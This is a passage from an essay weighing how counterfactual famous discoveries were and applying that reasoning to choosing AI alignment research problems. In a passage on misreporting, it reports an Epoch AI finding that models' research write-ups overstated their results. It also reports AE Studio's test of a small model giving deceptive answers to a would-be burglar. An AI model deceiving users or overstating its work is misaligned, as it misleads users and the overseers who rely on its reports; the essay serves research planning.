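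The top-voted answer nominated the Roman poet Lucretius, who wrote around 50 BCE that ill-formed creatures had died out because they could not feed themselves or breed. He also wrote that children can inherit features from their grandparents, and that objects of different weights fall equally fast through empty space. The reader who nominated him argued that so many correct ideas could not be due to chance. Judging that argument requires counting his wrong ideas too, such as his belief that the sun is about as big as it looks. His account of extinction also lacks the main part of Darwin's theory, in which small inherited differences build up into new species. There is little sign that later scientists got these results sooner because of him.

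### Darwin and Wallace

The historian Peter Bowler argues in *Darwin Deleted* (2013) that the theory of natural selection would have come late without Darwin, even though Alfred Russel Wallace reached the idea independently and his letter pushed Darwin into announcing it in 1858. Wallace had not worked the theory out as fully or connected it with the breeding of animals and plants, and he would have attracted less attention. Even with Darwin's book in print, many biologists around 1900 preferred other theories of evolution, and without it those theories would have faced less competition. James Lennox, a historian of Darwinism, similarly told *Nautilus* that with neither Darwin nor Wallace, a very different theory might well have won.

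The popularity of the other theories also counts against Darwin's impact. If most biologists did not accept natural selection until the twentieth century, they made little use of it before then, and Darwin's lead was partly wasted, as Mendel's was. He did quickly persuade them that species evolve. Without him, the bare idea of natural selection would have arrived at almost the same time, but a version with enough evidence to win people over could have taken decades longer, depending on how persuasive Wallace would have been on his own.

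### Medicine, microscopes and rubber

Both of Wentworth's medical examples look weaker on inspection. Pasteur's work came two centuries after the microscope, but most microscopes gave blurred images fringed with colour until opticians improved the lenses around 1830. Pasteur also had a strong rival in Robert Koch, who traced the life cycle of the anthrax bacterium in 1876, while Pasteur was still building his case. The surgeon Joseph Lister got the idea of antiseptic surgery from Pasteur, though one reader suggested that Pasteur had learned from Lister.

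Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928 but did not turn it into a medicine. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began that work at Oxford in 1939, after reading his paper. In the same year, René Dubos isolated a different antibiotic from soil bacteria in New York, so doctors would probably have had something comparable within a decade without Fleming's discovery. Penicillin saved so many lives that even a few years' delay would have meant many more deaths, so its impact was high even without a long lead over the alternatives.

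Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s through tiny lenses he made himself. Robert Hooke had described how to make such lenses in 1665, and he confirmed Leeuwenhoek's observations in 1677, which counts against readers' view that other lens-makers were decades behind. Until then, Hooke had lacked a reason to look. Leeuwenhoek also kept his best methods secret, which lengthened his lead but made it less useful to everyone else.

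Charles Goodyear discovered in 1839 that heating rubber with sulphur keeps it from melting in summer and cracking in winter. Thomas Hancock patented the process in England before Goodyear could, but he had worked from a sample of Goodyear's rubber, so his patent isn't evidence that someone else would soon have made the discovery without Goodyear. Goodyear had bought the rights to a sulphur treatment from another inventor, Nathaniel Hayward, which contradicts the nominating reader's belief that Goodyear worked alone for decades. Hayward might have discovered the effect of heat himself if Goodyear had not.

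Readers rejected four other candidates, and rightly:

- **The structure of DNA.** James Watson and Francis Crick believed their competitors were months behind. Rosalind Franklin's notebooks, which *Nautilus* describes, show that she had already worked out the double helix and the matching of its two strands.
- **Superconductivity.** Heike Kamerlingh Onnes found it in 1911, three years after he first made liquid helium. James Dewar was already studying how metals conduct at low temperatures.
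- **The cosmic microwave background**, radiation left over from the early universe. A group at Princeton was building a detector for it when two radio astronomers at Bell Labs picked it up by accident.
- **Chaos.** Edward Lorenz came across it in 1961 in a computer simulation of the weather, and the number of people running simulations was growing fast.

In the last three cases, a new instrument or machine had just made the discovery possible, and other people had one or would soon get one.

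### What the survivors share

General relativity and information theory hold up best, because others would probably have taken much longer to discover them and because researchers went on to use them. Einstein and Shannon were each asking a question that few others recognised. Many physicists wanted a theory of gravity, but Einstein was almost alone in thinking that it required a broader principle of relativity. Both men also brought in tools from other fields. Einstein took his geometry from mathematicians, and Shannon had studied logic and cryptography as well as engineering. Readers also nominated logical induction and singular learning theory, two areas of mathematics that interest alignment researchers, but these are too recent to judge.

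One reader had an AI system search for more examples and summarise what they had in common. The system listed unconventional backgrounds, a wide range of skills and relative isolation. Isolation does not fit the two best cases, because Einstein argued with Abraham, Nordström and Hilbert for years, and Shannon worked in one of the busiest laboratories in the world.

Even a trait that fits every case may not help cause such discoveries. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on questions that nobody else takes seriously, and five of them make a great discovery. A list like Wentworth's will include only those five, so everyone on it will have succeeded, though the real success rate was one in 200. Neglected questions would also fill the list because, on a crowded question, someone else would usually have made the discovery soon after. Testing whether a trait helps would require choosing researchers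 with and without it before knowing how their work turned out. Bell Labs offers a small comparison of that kind. It produced both information theory and the transistor within a year, so its management and culture cannot explain why one was years ahead and the other only months.

The delays in this table are rough estimates. Each assumes that the discoverer had worked on something else from the start.

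| Discovery | Nearest rival | Likely delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General relativity | Hilbert and Nordström, both drawing on Einstein | 15–30 years | Medium |
| Information theory | Wiener and Tuller, for part of it | 5–15 years | Low to medium |
| Special relativity | Poincaré and Lorentz | A few years | Medium |
| Mendel's laws | Several botanists in 1900 | 34 years, almost all unused | High |
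| Jumping genes | Molecular biologists in the 1960s | About 20 years, mostly unused | Medium |
| Natural selection | Wallace | Almost none for the idea, perhaps decades for a persuasive case | Low |
| Germ theory | Koch | Under 10 years | Medium |
| Penicillin | Dubos, with a different antibiotic | Under 10 years for a comparable drug | Low |
| Vulcanised rubber | Hayward | 5–15 years | Low |
| Transistor | Mataré and Welker | Months | High |
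| Structure of DNA | Franklin | About a year | High |

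## Choosing an alignment problem that others would not soon solve

Wentworth's question was about the history of science, not AI alignment. Using it to choose an alignment problem means combining it with Wentworth's other essays and with arguments from people who disagree with them.

*Leading The Parade* includes career advice for people who worry about AI. Wentworth often meets people who plan to take a PhD in machine learning, or a job at one of the three biggest AI labs, to gain status they can later use to change things. Wentworth suspects that many of them find status more familiar and easier to pursue than a hard research problem. The plan may not bring much status either, because junior employees at a large lab have little say in important decisions. Wentworth would tell anyone serious about this route to try something more ambitious, such as founding a company. These remarks, which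 Wentworth calls quick takes, apply only to people who want the job for its status. Someone might also join a lab to study its largest models or to get a safety method adopted there.

### Why researchers gather on the same problems

In December 2024 Wentworth made a much broader complaint in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a "postmortem". It compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth assumes that they work on easy problems instead of the ones human survival probably depends on, and tries to explain why.

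The main explanation is selection. Alice, an imaginary newcomer, spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when people cannot check. She correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which AIs argue opposite sides and a human judges. He gets some small results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying. They can see that he is producing something but can hardly measure whether it will ever help. When this happens across the field, most people end up on problems that yield quick results. Wentworth also describes Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees no way to start, turns back to something easier and justifies the choice afterwards.

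Wentworth's complaint is about which problems matter, and it would hold even if each easy problem had only one person working on it. But if the explanation is right, it also affects *h*, the annual chance that someone else makes the discovery. *h* will be high for easy problems, because many people will be working on them, and lower for hard problems, which will attract few.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a physics postdoc instead of typical science undergraduates from student clubs. Wentworth, who has only an undergraduate degree, told one critic that the important thing is to know a lot of applied mathematics. Wentworth's reason is that people start on a hard problem by noticing that it resembles something they know and borrowing the tools, as Einstein and Shannon both did.

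Many readers disagreed. A later reviewer in the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment* said that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensibly prioritizing problems people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of researchers in MATS, a training programme for the field. A more favourable reviewer found the account of Carol insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the central problem.

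Another commenter suggested that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, could be at a stage that AI itself once went through. For years many language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow imitation, and some of the papers that turned out to matter most, including those on GPT-2 and on how performance improves with scale, attracted little notice at first. Wentworth largely agreed, and said interpretability would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the world had about ten times as much time as it seems to have.

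Much of this dispute is about whether anyone can make progress on the hard problems. If nobody can, having few rivals doesn't help. Wentworth's evidence that some people can comes from conversations and from ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, and includes no count of how many succeed. The theory of flinching is also hard to test, because it treats any defence a researcher offers as a likely rationalization.

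### Logical induction and singular learning theory

One of the two alignment-related nominees in *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. Ordinary probability theory can't do this because it requires a reasoner to know every logical consequence of its beliefs.

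Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, treat each statement as a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. They require that no trader who uses a reasonably fast algorithm and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits. If the market always priced "this digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for digits too far along to calculate in time, a trader could sell a share in each such statement and gain about 10 cents per share on average, since only one in ten would pay out. These profits would grow without limit, which the requirement forbids, so the prices must settle near 10 cents.

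The reader who nominated logical induction judged that nobody else had been close, though most of the parts were available. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Ian Hacking with trying to relax the usual betting rules in 1967, and three computer scientists with designing a learning algorithm based on a betting market in 2012. The four-year gap after that algorithm is too short to be much evidence of a low *h*. Better evidence is that few people outside the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where all five authors worked, were trying to build such an algorithm. Garrabrant's colleagues there had already helped to produce partial results, and might have finished the work without him.

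Logical induction's uses so far are theoretical, and Garrabrant and colleagues called the algorithm impractical. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) discusses it mainly as a contrast, because logical induction relies on whichever methods have predicted well so far, while the paper's goal is estimates that follow from explicit arguments. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) suggests that AI agents able to read each other's code could use it to estimate how likely another agent is to cooperate before they have time to prove the answer. After ten years, logical induction may still be well ahead of its rivals, but it has brought little benefit yet, so having it years earlier has made little difference so far.

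The other nominee is singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed from around 2000. A large neural network can fit its training data with a vast number of settings, and the theory measures the volume of settings that produce each kind of solution. If ε is the largest error allowed, the volume that meets the limit shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ depends on the solution. Making the limit 100 times stricter leaves a hundredth of the volume if λ is 1, but a tenth if λ is ½. In the theory's idealized version of learning, solutions with a low λ are favoured because more settings produce them.

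The reader who nominated Watanabe's work knew of nobody else doing the same mathematics, but noted that the growth of deep learning might explain the timing of his books. Readers then argued over how much the theory explains. One asked whether it was just another way of talking about how broad a solution is, and a defender replied that this was like calling Newton's law of gravitation another way of talking about things falling down. A critic argued in more detail that the theory shows why a huge number of settings need not ruin a network's predictions, but not why the predictions are good.

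More people have taken up this theory. Statisticians widely use Watanabe's formula for comparing models, and Timaeus, a research group founded in 2023, estimates λ during training to find when a network's internal structure changes. Lionel Levine presents the theory to mathematicians as an account of which solution training finds. For alignment, though, Watanabe's early start mattered little until people had large networks to study, much as Mendel's mattered little before 1900. His impact on alignment therefore depends on how long the theory would have taken to appear once those networks existed and many more people were looking.

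### Questions to ask about a problem

Someone choosing a problem can't measure *h*, but can roughly estimate it and the other things that determine the work's value by asking five questions.

1. Who else is working on it? Count people who are trying to meet the same need in a different way, and people who would probably start if the field grew.
2. Do AI companies need it solved to sell their products? If so, they will pay for the work, and *h* is high even if no academic has heard of the problem.
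3. Will AI soon be able to solve it? This is most likely when a computer can check the answer.
4. Can you make progress? A trial of a few months should give either a partial result or a clear reason why the obvious approaches fail. Alice learned something useful from hers.
5. Will anyone use the result? Try to name the people who would, and what they would do differently.

AE Studio, a software company in Los Angeles, has built a research programme around the first question. In *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach* (2023), it argued that researchers had explored only a small part of the plausible ideas, and said it would therefore try several unusual ones. In one, the company trains a language model to represent itself and others more similarly, on the theory that deception depends on keeping the two distinct. To test this, the researchers asked models to tell a would-be burglar which room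 held something valuable. The training cut one small model's deceptive answers from 74% to 17%. This shows that the company could make progress on something few others were trying, but its lead would matter only if the method also worked on a capable model with a reason to deceive, which the test did not establish.

The second question matters most for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the first model is trained to give answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in 2017 that about 900 such comparisons were enough to train a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT.

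Some alignment researchers think RLHF did harm by making chatbots good enough to attract huge investment, which sped up the race to build more powerful AI. Christiano replied in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that companies could have got nearly as far by training models to imitate good answers. As RLHF became more valuable, it became more certain that someone would develop it. Critics answered that the timing of ChatGPT mattered because it determined when the investment arrived.

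The history supports Christiano's view of *h*. Other researchers had trained software from human feedback since about 2008, and every company with a chatbot needed it to follow instructions. But if RLHF would have arrived soon anyway, the work deserves less credit for its safety benefits as well as less blame for its harms. Christiano argued that researchers need basic methods in place before they can study harder problems, so the benefits depend on how much of that later work started sooner.

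### Choosing with a deadline

Alignment differs from most of science in that some solutions may be useful only if they arrive before a particular kind of AI does. Until now the value of a discovery has depended on how many years sooner people could use it. With a deadline, the main thing is whether anyone solves the problem in time. If the deadline is *n* years away and *p* is your chance of solving the problem before then, your expected contribution is:

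**value ∝ p × (1 − h)ⁿ**

The second part is the chance that nobody else solves the problem in those *n* years. The formula treats the two chances as independent and leaves out what else you could have done, so it is useful only for comparing problems.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two problems are equally important. You have a 50% chance of solving problem A, but so many others are working on it that *h* is also 50%. You have only a 5% chance of solving problem B, but almost nobody else is trying, so its *h* is 2%.

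| Case | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline in one year | 25% | 4.9% |
| Deadline in five years | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| Five years, and AI raises B's *h* to 50% after year two | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Five years, and AI also raises A's *h* to 75% after year two | 0.2% | 0.6% |

With a year left, A is about five times better, because the others may well not finish. With five years left, someone else will almost certainly solve A, so B is nearly three times better despite your poor odds of solving it. The two are equal at about three and a half years. So a researcher who expects dangerous AI soon should be more willing to join a crowded problem than one who expects it later, provided the chance of success is much higher there.

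### Whether AI will solve it first

In the third row, AI takes up problem B, which raises B's *h* to 50% and puts A ahead again. B would stay ahead if its *h* rose no higher than about 31%. Whether a jump to 50% is realistic depends on what kind of problem B is.

AI is solving precisely stated problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Besides resolving the Erdős conjecture, it had produced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra by July 2026. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao called the counterexample extremely quick to verify. A long gap in the record is therefore much weaker evidence of a low *h* than it was two years ago, at least for questions whose answers people can check.

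Lionel Levine lists several alignment problems like this, including how long a proof two programs must be able to search for to guarantee that they cooperate. Other researchers have already built an automated system that writes cooperation proofs for pairs of programs, in a form that a computer checks. Anyone taking a problem from Levine's list should assume that AI systems will soon be working on it too.

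The evidence is more mixed for research that involves experiments. OpenAI (November 2026), in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, reported that its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. But in each case a person had already decided what needed doing. Epoch AI (October 2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, came closer to testing problem B by asking two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, one achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%.

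A jump to 50% within two years is therefore a reasonable assumption for problems that someone can state exactly, and 50% may be too low. The assumption is less certain when the hard part is working out what to ask, as it was for Shannon. But at the current pace, those problems could also come within reach in two years.

This discount should not apply only to unusual or theoretical work, though. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has written on how to prioritize such research, points out that if we discount one kind of alignment research because AI could do it later, we must discount all the others in the same way. In the last row of the table, AI raises the *h* of the crowded problem as well, and B comes out ahead again, although both are worth far less than before.

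The work that loses least value is whatever people need before they can hand research over to AI, such as ways to tell whether an AI's research is sound. This work must be finished before the handover, so later AI can't do it in time. Epoch AI found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, so such checks are already needed. Because the deadline is close, the formula favours problems on which a researcher has a good chance of success, even if others are working on them.

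### When a neglected problem is the wrong choice

A problem may have few people on it because others tried it and gave up for good reasons. Their failures should lower your estimate of *p* as well as *h*. It helps to find out whether anyone seriously tried. If several able people did, you need something they lacked, such as a new tool or a method from another field. If nobody did, the lack of progress is much weaker evidence that the problem is hard.

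Crowded work can also be the most important. The table assumes that A and B matter equally, but with five years left and no help from AI, A would be the better choice if solving it were about three times as valuable as solving B. Two alignment problems can easily differ in importance by more than that. A crowded field may also need many people at once to run different experiments or check each other's results, in which case one more person's work doesn't simply duplicate someone else's. Finishing slightly sooner is also worth a lot when other researchers are waiting for the result, as explained in the small-delay argument.

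Finally, the formula counts a solution as a success even if nobody uses it. If there is only a one in ten chance that AI developers would adopt the answer to B, its 4.5% falls to 0.45%, and A is better again unless its answer is similarly unlikely to be adopted. Logical induction has this difficulty, and McClintock's work on maize had it for 20 years. A researcher who picks a neglected problem may have to spend as much effort persuading people to use the answer as finding it. A job at a lab could help with that more than Wentworth's remarks about status suggest.
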